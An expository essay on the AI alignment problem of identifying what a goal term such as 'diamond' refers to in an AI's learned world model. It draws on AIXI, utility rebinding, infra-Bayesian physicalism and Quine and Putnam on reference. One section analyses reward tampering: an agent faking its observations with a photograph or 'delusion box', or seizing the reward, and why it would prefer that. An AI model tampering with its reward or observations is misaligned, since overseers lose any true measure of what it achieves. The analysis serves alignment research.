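# Identifying What a Goal Term Such as "Diamond" Refers to in an AI's Model of the World

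## Goal terms, world models and reference

When someone asks an AI system to make diamonds, the word "diamond" names a concept in that person's model of the world. The system plans with a different model, learned from data, which may divide the world in ways that a jeweller or chemist would not recognise. Something has to connect the word to the right part of the system's model, or to the right things in the world, before the request can guide what the system does. How to make that connection is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people intend.

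The video game Minecraft provides a small working example, in which an experienced player needs about 20 minutes to reach a diamond. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced the first program to find diamonds there from scratch, without human recordings to learn from. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learned to do so from recordings alone. It first learned from 2,541 hours of human play to predict how each mouse and keyboard action changes the picture on the screen, then practised inside its own predictions. Getting a diamond takes more than 20,000 actions, and when the researchers tested Dreamer 4 in the real game, it got one in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long episodes.

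The recordings came with a log of game events, which Hafner and colleagues used to mark the moments when a player completed one of 20 tasks. A small network learned to predict those marks from the larger network's internal state, and the agent was trained to get high predictions from the small network. None of this used the word "diamond". The method works because Minecraft's code defines what counts as a diamond and the game records each one, but no such log exists outside a game.

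### The basic terms

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. A goal term, such as "diamond", is a word or phrase that names what the agent should bring about. Its referent is the thing or kind of thing in the world that the term picks out. The referent of "diamond" is actual diamonds, including those nobody has dug up yet.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses "world model" for any learned representation that captures enough about an environment to help with understanding, prediction or decisions. An agent's ontology is the set of objects, properties and states it uses to model the world. A jeweller's ontology contains stones, settings and carats, a chemist's contains carbon atoms and bonds, and a trained network's contains whatever distinctions its training produced.

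In Zhu's formal picture the world is in some state at each moment, and the agent receives only an observation that depends on that state, often incompletely. An observable is a quantity that the agent's model predicts and that the agent can check directly, such as the brightness of one pixel in a camera image of a ring. A latent variable is a quantity that the model infers from observables and that the agent never observes. Whether the stone in the ring is diamond or cubic zirconia is a latent variable. So are most of the things people care about, as Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, points out: even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it. (Engineers also use "latent" for the internal vectors of a neural network. Such a vector may or may not contain anything that amounts to a variable for diamonds.)

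A utility function assigns each possible state of the world a number for how good it is. For a diamond-making agent, the number might be the count of diamonds. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, writes such a function as U: O → ℝ, where O is the set of states in some ontology and ℝ the real numbers. Because U accepts only states in O, a programmer who wants to write U by hand must be able to read O. De Blanc observes that this is reasonable to expect if the programmer designed the ontology, but much less so if the agent learned it from experience. Zhu's introduction avoids this difficulty by taking the function that scores success as given, and a footnote adds that designing one is an engineering problem in its own right.

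### Four questions in one request

People who discuss the request for diamonds often run four questions together.

1. Does the AI's model contain anything that corresponds to the human concept? A model trained only on photographs of jewellery might lump diamonds with cubic zirconia, since the photographs give little reason to separate them.
2. Can we find it there? Dreamer 4 has two billion adjustable numbers, and none of them carries a label.
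3. Does it pick out the right things in the world? Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, cite an image classifier that learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves. A "diamond" variable that responded to black velvet would be no better.
4. Does the AI act on it? A geologist with no wish to own a diamond has the concept as fully as any collector.

The first three questions concern identification, and the fourth concerns motivation. None of the four covers failures caused by ordinary incompetence. For example, Dreamer 4 did not obtain a diamond in more than 99% of its episodes, most likely because the task is long and hard.

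The division matters because solving one problem can leave the others unsolved. Better tools for inspecting networks do not help if the model never formed the concept, and an agent can have a well-formed concept of diamond without caring about diamonds. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (Turner, 2022) gives a speculative account of how one might train a diamond-making AI. Its list of open problems has separate entries for ensuring that the AI forms the concept of diamond and ensuring that it forms a tendency to act on that concept.

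There is also a prior doubt, about whether a capable agent needs a world model at all. Some systems learn directly which action to take and have no separate part that makes predictions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that if such a system is competent enough, the predictions are there anyway. They consider goals made of up to n steps in sequence, and an agent that achieves every such goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance of success. Let P be the true probability that a given action leads from one given state to another. The agent's choices alone then determine an estimate of P whose error is at most

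√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method offers the agent either-or goals and observes which half it pursues, since a competent agent will pursue the half that is likelier to succeed. For an even chance (P = ½) and a flawless agent (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and at most 0.01 when n is 5,001. The method recovers nothing from agents that look only one step ahead, and Richens and colleagues proved that no other method could do better. Their theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of a finite world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state, and to agents that act partly at random.

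The theorem takes the list of world states as given, and the experimenter defines every goal in terms of that list. The theorem guarantees accurate prediction from one state to the next, but an agent could satisfy it without any part of its machinery representing diamonds as such.

### Why diamonds

A request for happiness would raise the same four questions, plus the question of what people mean by happiness. People disagree about that, and no one has written down the answer. This fifth question doesn't seem to arise for "diamond".

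Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, chose the example for this reason. The task is to describe a program that, on an impossibly large computer, would create about as much diamond as physics allows. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, regardless of how many neutrons it has. The utility of a whole history of the universe is roughly the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded in this way. An early version of the page had three bonds instead of four, which describes graphite, until a reader questioned it. Errors like that are easy to catch, but a harder problem remains even when the definition is correct.

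Yudkowsky argues that nobody could write a program to make as many diamonds as possible, even for an imaginary computer with no practical limits. Slow hardware therefore can't explain the difficulty, and neither can the complexity of human values, because the goal is simple. Turner uses diamonds for much the same reasons but sets a lower bar for success, since the AI has to make a great many diamonds but need not make as many as possible. The AI would fail if it pursued a proxy (a measurable stand-in that agrees with the intended goal in ordinary cases) that turned out to have little to do with diamonds.

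Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented under Yudkowsky's page that the example was good to have at hand, but that he doubted it was much easier than the real problem. He may well be right, but the example would still be useful because it shows a difficulty that remains once disputes about values are removed. Also, the definition is precise only for a reader whose ontology already includes carbon atoms.

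### Wanting diamonds and wanting pictures of them

An apparently simple way around the problem is to define the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, for example by rewarding the agent whenever its camera shows a diamond. Designers may be unable to read the agent's learned model, but they know the format of its inputs because they installed the camera. De Blanc notes that the range of possible inputs is one part of an agent's ontology that stays the same when the agent replaces its model. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, has a goal of this type because it maximizes the numbers that arrive on its reward channel.

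But wanting diamonds in the camera image is a different goal from wanting diamonds. Here, an agent "wants" something only in the sense that it chooses actions by how much of that thing it expects to result. An agent with the first goal can achieve it with a real diamond, but also with cut glass, a photograph taped over the lens, or a recording fed into the cable. De Blanc therefore called the approach unsatisfactory, since the people who build an agent care about the changes it makes in the world, and the reward is only a stand-in for those.

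Arbital's *Environmental goals*, a page on the wiki where Yudkowsky also published the diamond problem, explains why training may not reveal whether an agent aims at real diamonds or at reward. The page uses an apricot on a plate as its example, which is replaced here with a diamond. Let E₁ be 1 when there is a real diamond on the plate and 0 otherwise, and let R be the reward. During training, the designers restrict the agent's actions so that it cannot fake diamonds or seize the reward button. Under those restrictions, R always equals E₁, so an agent that aims at E₁ and an agent that aims at R behave identically. Later the agent gains a wider range of actions, some of which produce R = 1 while E₁ = 0 and take less effort than finding a diamond. The difference in aims therefore shows up only after the agent has become more capable, when a wrong goal can do more harm.

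*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) sets out a calculation by Ring and Orseau that shows how strong an agent's incentive to fake its observations can be. They imagine a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. The box yields a constant reward of 1, and honest work yields an average of r, which is less than 1. If the agent assigns probability p to the box existing, seeking the box is worth at least p, and honest work is worth at most rp + (1 − p). Seeking the box is therefore better whenever p exceeds 1/(2 − r). An agent that earns 0.9 from honest work will switch by the time it is about 91% sure the box exists, and exploring can bring p arbitrarily close to 1.

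More evidence would not solve this problem. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne consider an idealized agent that has to learn its goal from the rewards people send. People send a large reward when something in the world pleases them, but the agent may conclude that they were pleased by sending the reward itself. No observation can refute this, because the reward arrives in either case and the agent has never encountered it separately from what it indicates.

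These arguments all depend on the assumption that the agent aims at its reward. Whether training produces such agents is a question about motivation. Turner's account ends with an AI that cares mostly about diamonds and only weakly about reward.

Tampering with the scorer is one part of the problem that has a known solution. Demski, in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, describes agents that judge each plan with their current utility function, whereas a standard reward-seeking agent predicts the score it will later receive. Agents of the first kind gain nothing by tampering with the scorer, but photographs of diamonds can still satisfy their utility function if it takes camera images as input. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) make the same distinction in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. Their running example is a grid on which an agent earns a point for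 each diamond it pushes into a goal area and loses one for each rock. The agent could cheat by rewriting the rule that counts the stones or by corrupting the information that the rule receives.

Hibbard addresses the corrupted information by defining utility on the agent's learned model of the world rather than on its observations. A plan to tape a photograph over the camera lens then gains no utility, because the model predicts a covered lens and no additional diamonds. But the utility function now has to count the diamonds in a model that nobody wrote by hand, which is the problem that using the camera was meant to avoid.

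### How the problem developed

De Blanc's 2011 paper posed the problem for an agent that replaces its own model and has to carry its utility function over to the new one. Yudkowsky's diamond maximizer followed in 2015, and Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* used it to introduce the task of linking a goal to an agent's model when nobody knows in advance what that model will look like. In 2020 Wentworth described the pointers problem, which starts from human values. People's values depend on latent variables in their own models, and someone has to specify what those variables correspond to in the world or in another model. Since then, language models have learned from human text to use the word "diamond" fluently, and Zhu treats them as implicit world models. This makes it hard to believe that a capable system would have no concept of diamond at all, but it helps less with the other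 three questions. Rane and colleagues argue that fluent use of a word is poor evidence that two speakers share the concept behind it, and they look to cognitive science and the study of trained networks for ways to measure how closely the speakers' concepts match.

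## Why a definition of diamond written in advance can fail

Yudkowsky's definition, which counts carbon atoms bonded to exactly four others, has some problems with real chemistry. These problems are much worse when an agent has to apply the definition to a model it learned itself.

### Counting carbon atoms

If diamond is defined as any carbon atom bonded to four other carbon atoms, some of the atoms in neopentane qualify, although neopentane is a gas at room temperature. Each molecule of this hydrocarbon has five carbon atoms, and the middle one is bonded to the other four. Seventy-two grams of neopentane contain as many qualifying atoms as 12 grams (60 carats) of diamond. In butyl rubber, the material of many inner tubes, the share is slightly higher, at about one in four carbon atoms compared with one in five in neopentane.

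The definition also leaves things out. The diamond lattice consists of joined cages of ten carbon atoms, and the carbons in adamantane form one such cage. But each of them has only two or three carbon neighbours, with hydrogen on the remaining bonds, so none meets the definition. Among molecules made of these cages fused together, the smallest with a qualifying atom is triamantane, which has three cages and 18 carbons. Atoms on the surface of a real diamond also have too few carbon neighbours to qualify. In an ideal cube of diamond one millimetre across, only about one atom in two million is on the surface, so the omission hardly matters. In a grain five nanometres across, about one atom in ten is on the surface.

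A programmer could add a clause requiring that the four neighbours also have four carbon neighbours each. That excludes neopentane and rubber, but it also excludes a second layer of atoms in every real diamond. Neither definition would do much harm in a maximizer, because a far larger share of the carbon atoms qualify in a solid lattice than in any gas or rubber. The agent would still make diamond or something very like it, possibly lonsdaleite, a rarer crystal in which every interior carbon also has four carbon neighbours. But an agent asked for only 60 carats under the original definition could deliver a canister of neopentane.

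A chemist can find and fix faults like these, but Arbital describes two further problems that better chemistry would not fix. Programmers may not know what the world is ultimately made of, so their definition of a carbon atom may rest on mistaken physics. Even with perfect physics, they may not know how the agent's model represents carbon atoms. The tutorial *Ontology identification* compares the first problem to an unknown territory and the second to an unknown map.

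### AIXI and its unreadable hypotheses

AIXI, the reward-maximizing agent with unlimited computing power, shows the problem of the unknown map in a pure form. It works as follows.

1. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that take its actions as input and output a prediction of what it will sense, including its reward.
2. Before any data arrive, it gives each program a weight that halves with every additional bit of length. A program ten bits longer than another therefore starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight.
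3. Programs that predict the incoming data well gain weight, and programs that predict badly lose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* describes this as narrowing down the class of environments the agent might be in.
4. For each available action, AIXI adds up the future reward that the programs predict, multiplied by their weights, on the assumption that it will go on choosing in the same way. It then takes the action with the highest total.

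Other agents can beat AIXI in a particular environment, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that none achieves a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. No real computer can run AIXI. A finite version, AIXI-tl, considers only programs shorter than l bits that run in less than time t.

If programmers want AIXI to maximize diamonds instead of reward, then in step 4 they need a number of diamonds for each program and each action. They can read only each program's predictions of webcam data. A program that predicts the webcam data perfectly may contain a model of the world detailed down to the atoms, but the programmers don't know the model's format or which part of the program's memory stands for carbon. They also can't work out the format once and reuse it, because the hypotheses include every possible program, and two programs that predict well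 may have completely different internal structures.

Arbital describes an extreme case in which a program predicts the webcam data by simulating a large universe where a superintelligent civilization evolves, then giving that civilization a motive to predict the next bit. To count diamonds in this program, a utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilization, decode its thoughts and locate a concept resembling diamond. Even then, it would get a count only if the civilization had worked out how many diamonds there are. This case is far-fetched, but AIXI's definition doesn't exclude it, and a utility function written in advance has to work with whatever programs turn out to predict best.

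A more general utility function does not help if it still takes the wrong kind of input. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function, which roughly means one where events in the distant future make less and less difference. These functions cover a huge range of goals, but each depends only on the agent's history of actions and sensory inputs, so diamonds that never affect that history can't affect the utility.

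One could instead require a utility function that accepts every hypothesis as it stands. A comment under *Save the princess*, a discussion of AIXI and utility functions, points out that a proposal along these lines assumes the utility function already covers every computable ontology, so that the agent can apply it to whichever one turns out to be correct. Nobody knows how to write such a function for diamonds.

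### A universe made only of atoms

If the trouble comes from allowing arbitrary programs as hypotheses, the programmers could allow only programs they can read. Arbital explores this idea with a variant called AIXI-atomic. Programmers in about 1900 would know about atoms but not about nuclei or quantum mechanics. They could restrict the agent's hypotheses to simulated universes of classical atoms, all written in one format that gives each atom a type (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function could then be one line that counts the type-6 atoms whose list contains exactly four other type-6 atoms.

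The thought experiment makes several assumptions that simplify the programmers' task. The real universe contains one indestructible computer, powerful enough to run the agent. Every simulated universe also contains such a computer, and a fixed rule for turning simulated light on the webcam into webcam data, so the agent can always locate itself. The simulated physics, with some ad hoc adjustments, reproduces everything the programmers have observed so far.

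Then the agent sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. No simple arrangement of classical atoms explains them, and the agent has no quantum hypotheses to switch to. But a computer built of classical atoms can simulate quantum physics, so the simplest hypothesis that still fits the data is that an enormous computer of this kind is simulating a quantum universe and feeding the results to the webcam.

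The utility function runs on this hypothesis without an error. It looks for type-6 objects and finds them in the outer universe, among the atoms of the enormous computer and its surroundings. Everything in our universe, including every diamond, exists in this hypothesis only as a pattern in the computer's memory, so the utility function counts none of it. AIXI-atomic would choose its actions to increase the amount of diamond in the outer universe. Arbital does not predict what those actions would be, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

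Perhaps the mistake was to forbid quantum hypotheses. Suppose, then, that the agent may consider them, but that its utility function finds no type-6 objects in them and always returns zero. The agent now holds correct beliefs about physics, and it behaves exactly as before. Let A be the set of hypothetical worlds with fundamental carbon atoms and Q the set of all the others. Let P(w) be the probability of world w, U(w, a) the amount of diamond in w if the agent takes action a, and c the constant that the utility function returns on Q. The expected utility of a is

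EU(a) = Σ_{w in A} P(w) U(w, a) + c P(Q).

The last term is the same for every action, so it can't affect which action comes out best. An agent that gives the worlds in Q zero probability has the expected utility

EU₀(a) = (1 / P(A)) Σ_{w in A} P(w) U(w, a).

This is the first formula without the constant term, divided by a positive number that does not depend on a, so the two agents rank all actions in the same order.

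Suppose the agent with correct beliefs is 99.9999% sure that it lives in a quantum world. One plan would fill that world with diamond, but the utility function assigns the world zero utility whether or not the agent carries out the plan. A second plan would make no diamond there, but would add a single atom of diamond in the one-in-a-million case that carbon is fundamental. The agent chooses the second plan because, in effect, it cares only about diamond made of fundamental carbon. More evidence about physics makes worlds with such carbon less probable, but the agent still chooses plans for their effects in those worlds.

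A utility function written in terms of quarks and quantum fields, which programmers know about today, could still fail. The tutorial *Ontology identification* argues that this picture of the universe's basic ingredients is less than a century old, and that another layer may lie underneath. If one does, an agent with a fixed list of ingredients would repeat AIXI-atomic's mistake one level down.

### Moving a goal to a new model

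After discovering nuclear physics, a sensible agent would instead decide that the things it had been calling carbon atoms are nuclei with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would go on making diamonds. Arbital calls the task of producing this behaviour the utility rebinding problem. Utility rebinding means redefining the terms of a utility function so that the function applies to a new model of the world.

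People used the word "diamond" long before anyone discovered that diamonds are made of carbon, and they seem to rebind such words with little effort. They find it harder to rebind words that matter more to them. Arbital suggests that someone who learns that people are made of atoms, and concludes that love can't be real, has the same kind of trouble, because describing people as atoms doesn't trigger the feelings we evolved to have about them.

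De Blanc had already tried some methods for rebinding on a few examples, though none was a general solution, so the page's statement that nobody had even a candidate formula goes a little too far. A formula would also have to handle borderline cases such as carbon-14, which the old model did not distinguish. An agent that planned to ask its programmers what to do would first have to find them in its new model.

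Arbital argues that these problems will start long before an AI overturns modern physics. A realistic agent doesn't have the computing power to simulate everything atom by atom, so it uses whatever description does the job with little computation, such as wings for aerodynamics, atoms for chemistry, and nuclei for nuclear engineering. Whenever it finds a more efficient description, the part of its model that represents diamonds may move or change shape, even if its beliefs about what diamonds are made of stay the same. In the tutorial's example, a programmer shows an agent graphite and diamond on the webcam and notes which parts of the model respond. The programmer has just located carbon when the agent reorganizes its model to save computing time.

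This seems the strongest part of the case because it requires no exotic physics, though it assumes that the agent revises its own representation. Both texts grant that an AI with fixed algorithms and a known, stable way of storing knowledge might avoid the problem in practice.

A reader commenting on the Arbital page objected that the problem is an artifact of the example. The reader argued that diamond is so easy to define that it tempts people to specify a model of the world by hand, which everyone agrees is a dead end. An agent that learned from its perceptions what a word refers to could use the same mechanism after its model of physics changed, updating its beliefs about the referent along with its other beliefs. If so, it would not need a separate formula for rebinding. The objection works against AIXI-atomic, which has no such mechanism. But someone still has to specify the mechanism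 and connect what it learns to what the agent pursues. The reader accepted that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a genuine problem.

### Proposed repairs

Most of the repairs discussed on Arbital begin with a more transparent hypothesis space, which can still explain any data but whose hypotheses have parts that a utility function can refer to. One candidate is the dynamic Bayesian network, a list of variables with a rule for how each depends on the others at the current or previous moment. Because the rules describe causes, a utility function can refer to the cause of a picture, which would make no sense if the hypothesis were an arbitrary program.

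Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* gives a small example in which a definition written in advance works. The environment has three variables, s, r and v, each true or false. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new value of s is true when exactly one of r and v was true at the previous step, except that 1% of the time the result is reversed. The agent observes s and v but not r. It earns 1 whenever it sets a switch to match "the environment variable that is not observed", a description written before the agent has any model.

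The agent's observations usually repeat every seven steps. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few to track a cycle of seven, so the agent needs a third variable in its model, and the description identifies that variable. Hibbard proves that the agent will then not fake its observations, although it could. Faking them would hide s and v, so the 1% errors would make its guesses about r worse, which would lower its expected utility.

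This approach depends on the agent finding the simplest model. A model with two hidden variables, one a copy of the other, would predict just as well, but the description would match both. Hibbard acknowledges that a description may match several variables or none. He treats a single match as an assumption about the environment that the designers have to get right, and he expects that people who build agents for the physical world will manage this.

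Transparency can also fail as it did for AIXI-atomic. A network of causes can simulate any computer with limited memory. If the world is awkward to describe in the network's own terms, the best hypothesis may be a network that simulates some other program. Its variables would be that program's memory cells, and the causal links between them would be steps in a computation, so the programmers could read every variable and still not find a diamond.

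Suppose the winning model has a natural category for diamonds, say number 803,844 in a long list. The utility function still has to find it. It could search for a structural description, such as things made of six protons, six neutrons and six electrons, each bonded to four similar things in a tetrahedral pattern. This search can run again whenever the model changes, so the programmers don't need to know the category's number. But they have to guess how the model will represent atoms. A search for protons finds nothing in a model that represents a diamond as a single hard, clear object, or in one that has replaced protons with something more fundamental.

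A search could also start from examples, by looking for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. This avoids chemistry and could work for a model of the world that doesn't include atoms. But a picture has many causes, as the tutorial *Ontology identification* points out, including the light that reached the camera, the diamond, the geological pressure that formed it, and the laws of physics. Several sets of pictures might narrow this down. Photographs of one stone under different lamps would help rule out the light, and photographs of laboratory-grown diamonds would help rule out geological pressure. The tutorial leaves open which pictures and rules would distinguish diamonds from every other sparkling white thing, even when a powerful agent is looking for whatever object is easiest to produce and still passes.

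Arbital also describes a stranger problem, in which a distant superintelligence runs many simulations of the agent and the agent can't tell whether it is in one of them. The simulation may then be the most probable cause of the agent's pictures, and the superintelligence can decide what that cause is. This problem requires an agent advanced enough to reason about distant superintelligences, so it isn't a reason to expect trouble from a simple system.

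Finally, the goal could attach to a model with several levels. The agent might start with a concept of hard, sparkling stuff called diamond, learn that the stuff consists of carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours, and later learn that carbon atoms have nuclei with six protons. The goal stays attached to the top level, and each discovery changes only the levels below it. This resembles what people do, and it would handle changes in both physics and efficient representation. It would also let the agent correct the chemist's definition, since no quantity of adamantane or neopentane is hard and sparkling. But it requires a theory of how an agent should assign probabilities across levels and keep them consistent, and according to Arbital nobody had proposed one, even for a computer with unlimited processing power. The page suggests starting with two levels.

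### A formal proposal based on computations

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) presents a formal theory directly relevant to rebinding and sketches a diamond maximizer. Each of the agent's hypotheses has its own set Φ of physical states, so one hypothesis can describe atoms and another quantum fields. A utility function written for one Φ will not apply to another.

Kosoy and Appel reject the obvious remedy of giving every hypothesis a translation map ν: Φ → Φ₀, where Φ₀ is a fixed ontology in which the goal makes sense, because it makes the descriptions of some absurd hypotheses too short. In their example, an agent values paperclips and considers a world in which the fine-structure constant (a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism) doubles if all paperclips are red. Describing "all paperclips are red" in the language of physics takes a very long description,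 but it takes only a few words if the hypothesis already contains a map from physics to paperclips. An agent that favours short hypotheses would therefore assign far too much probability to such worlds.

Their alternative is to define value over the computations the universe carries out. The programmers pick any theory of physics in which "diamond" has a clear meaning, such as ordinary quantum chemistry, and write a program that simulates it. A history containing diamonds counts as real if the universe carries out the computation that simulates that history. The true physics may look quite different from the chosen theory, as long as the simulation's results make a difference to what happens.

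The theory makes "carries out" precise. Take a program that outputs 0 or 1, and let φ(0) and φ(1) be the probabilities of the various physical states given each output. Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability that the universe is not running the program can be as high as

1 − d(φ(0), φ(1)),

but no higher. Here d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that φ(0) and φ(1) give to any one event. Suppose the only physical fact is whether a lamp is lit, with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.3 if it is 0. Then d is 0.6, and the universe is running the program with probability at least 0.6. If the lamp behaved the same way in both cases, d would be 0 and the program might not be running at all.

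This improves on having no formula, because a goal defined in terms of one theory of physics can apply to worlds with different physics. But the programmers still have to choose the definition. Kosoy and Appel note that a definition based on a diamond's visible properties and one based on its molecular structure might agree in our universe and differ in others, and that neither is the single right choice. They did not know how to treat a theory of physics with random events. Their theory also applies only to agents whose hypotheses take this form, and doesn't provide a way to find diamonds in a network that has learned its own model of the world.

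The original version also implied that running more computations could never make the world worse. This restriction is acceptable for a diamond maximizer, since a world without diamonds is already as bad as possible, but people can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) changed the definitions to remove the restriction.

Ogren also explains that such an agent does not care where a computation takes place, unless the location affects which other computations take place. A detailed enough computer simulation of a diamond would then seem to count as much as a diamond in the ground, so the agent might build computers and make no diamonds.

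## Why correct predictions do not settle what a term refers to

If a programmer thinks she has found the variable for diamonds in an agent's model, the obvious test is whether it predicts correctly. The variable should rise when a diamond is coming down the conveyor belt and fall when someone takes the diamond away. Philosophers studying human language explained decades ago how a candidate can pass every test of this kind and still stand for something else.

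### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

In 1960 the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist studying a language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and a local speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist asks "Gavagai?" in other situations, finds that speakers say yes whenever a rabbit is in view, and translates the word as "rabbit". But the word might instead refer to undetached rabbit parts, or to rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts and rabbit stages, so the speakers' answers fit all three translations.

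Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a rabbit part and a rabbit stage. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to know which local expression means "the same as". A linguist who prefers stages can translate that expression as "belongs to the same rabbit as", and the speakers' statements still come out true. *Gavagai again* (Williams, 2008) gives Quine's conclusion that there is no fact of the matter about how the word divides its reference. Critics have looked for counterexamples in combinations of words. If a brown rabbit has one white foot, "white gavagai" ought to be true of the foot on the parts reading. The linguist can reply by translating "white" as "part of a white animal", a clumsy translation that still fits what the speakers say.

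Under all three readings, the term applies exactly when a diamond is present, but the number of things it refers to differs, which matters if an agent maximizes that number. If the term refers to diamonds, the agent gains by cutting one stone into a thousand. If it refers to undetached parts of diamonds, the agent loses with every cut, because the cut destroys all the parts that lay across it. If it refers to diamond stages, the agent gains by making stones last. Yudkowsky's definition, which adds up the time that carbon atoms spend bonded, is closest to the stage reading.

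### Rival theories with the same predictions

Quine also asked whether two different theories could fit all possible observations. In *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, Quine (1975) swaps the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a theory of physics (quoted in Johannesson (2022), *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*). Neither word occurs in any report of an observation, so the new theory makes the same predictions as the old one, even though the two contradict each other when taken literally. Quine agreed with the ordinary view that they are the same theory in different words.

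The swap does matter for a utility function that looks for a word, because a function that rewarded electrons before the swap rewards molecules afterwards. Johannesson describes a worse case, a construction that replaces "carbon" everywhere with a new word, "carbon*", and adds the sentence "There is no carbon." The predictions again stay the same, but a search for carbon now finds nothing, much as AIXI-atomic found no carbon in a quantum world.

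Quine was interested in whether theories have rivals that make the same predictions but that no redefinition of terms could turn back into the original. He left this open. Johannesson proved that they do, for every consistent theory that postulates infinitely many unobserved things and whose axioms a computer could list. The proof concerns theories written in formal logic, which a neural network is not. Still, it shows that identical predictions do not, in general, guarantee that two agents' models can be translated into each other by redefining terms.

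### The permutation argument

Quine's rival theories contain different sentences, but Hilary Putnam found a way to change what the words refer to while keeping every sentence and its truth value. PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* explains that shuffling the objects of the world may make "cat" apply to cherries.

Suppose the world contains a diamond, a glass bead and a stick of chalk. People call these objects A, B and C, and also use the words "diamond", "transparent" and "scratches". Now change what every word refers to by replacing the diamond with the bead, the bead with the chalk and the chalk with the diamond.

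| Word | Ordinary referent | Referent after the shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| A | the diamond | the bead |
| B | the bead | the chalk |
| C | the chalk | the diamond |
| "diamond" | the diamond | the bead |
| "transparent" | the diamond, the bead | the bead, the chalk |
| "scratches" | diamond–bead, diamond–chalk, bead–chalk | bead–chalk, bead–diamond, chalk–diamond |

"A is a diamond" was true because A referred to the diamond. It is still true because A now refers to the bead, and "diamond" now applies to the bead. "B is a diamond" is still false. "A scratches C" was true of the diamond and the chalk, and it is now true of the bead and the diamond because "scratches" now refers to a relation that includes that pair. "Every diamond is transparent" is also still true.

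The same holds for every sentence in the language. The new interpretation J assigns each name the object π(I(name)), where I is the ordinary interpretation and π is the shuffle. A predicate is true of π(x) under J exactly when it is true of x under I, and likewise for pairs. Because π never sends two objects to the same place, each simple sentence is true under J exactly when it is true under I. The truth value of a sentence built with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth values of its parts. "Some" and "every" range over all the objects, and π only rearranges those. So sentences built from simple ones in these ways also keep their truth values.

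There are six ways to shuffle three objects, counting the one that leaves everything in place, and four of the six move the word "diamond" to a different object. There are 3,628,800 ways to shuffle ten objects, and if one of the objects is a diamond, 90% of the shuffles move the word.

Changing the world, for example by smashing the bead, may not reveal the wrong interpretation, because the shuffle of referents can differ from one possible situation to the next. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (Williams, 2011) describes deviant interpretations that preserve the conditions under which each sentence would be true, and so agree with the ordinary interpretation about which sentences are true in every possible situation. On one of them, "that puffin" refers to a small furry creature in orbit around Alpha Centauri.

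How we interpret the parts of a speaker or an AI doesn't change how either behaves. The ambiguity is a problem for someone who wants to specify a goal by naming one of those parts, or to infer the agent's goal from them. The wiring of the camera and motors helps, because it settles which physical quantity each pixel measures and what each command moves. Any acceptable reinterpretation must keep those meanings fixed. But whether a stone is diamond or zirconia is a latent variable, which has no such wiring to settle what it refers to.

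Putnam argued that programmers can't fix the reference of "diamond" by adding a sentence such as "'Diamond' refers to the stones that caused our samples", because the sentence is just more theory. A shuffle can reinterpret its words, including "refers" and "caused", along with the rest. The philosopher David Lewis replied in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that this confuses a constraint on reference with a sentence stating it. The constraint is a condition that the correct interpretation has to meet, whether or not anyone writes it down. An actual causal link between stones and data is a fact about the world, while writing "caused" in an instruction only adds a sentence. If Lewis is right, longer instructions can't fix reference by themselves and something outside the text has to, though philosophers disagree about what that is.

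### More and less natural referents

Lewis himself proposed that what a word refers to depends partly on which differences exist in nature. Most possible collections of things are arbitrary, like his example of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. A few have boundaries that follow real differences in nature, and these are more eligible to be what a word refers to. Lewis counted the properties of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, as the most natural. Any other property is less natural the longer its shortest definition in terms of those. After the shuffle, "transparent" applies to whatever the shuffle assigns to a transparent thing. This takes longer to define than transparency does, so Lewis's proposal favors the ordinary interpretation.

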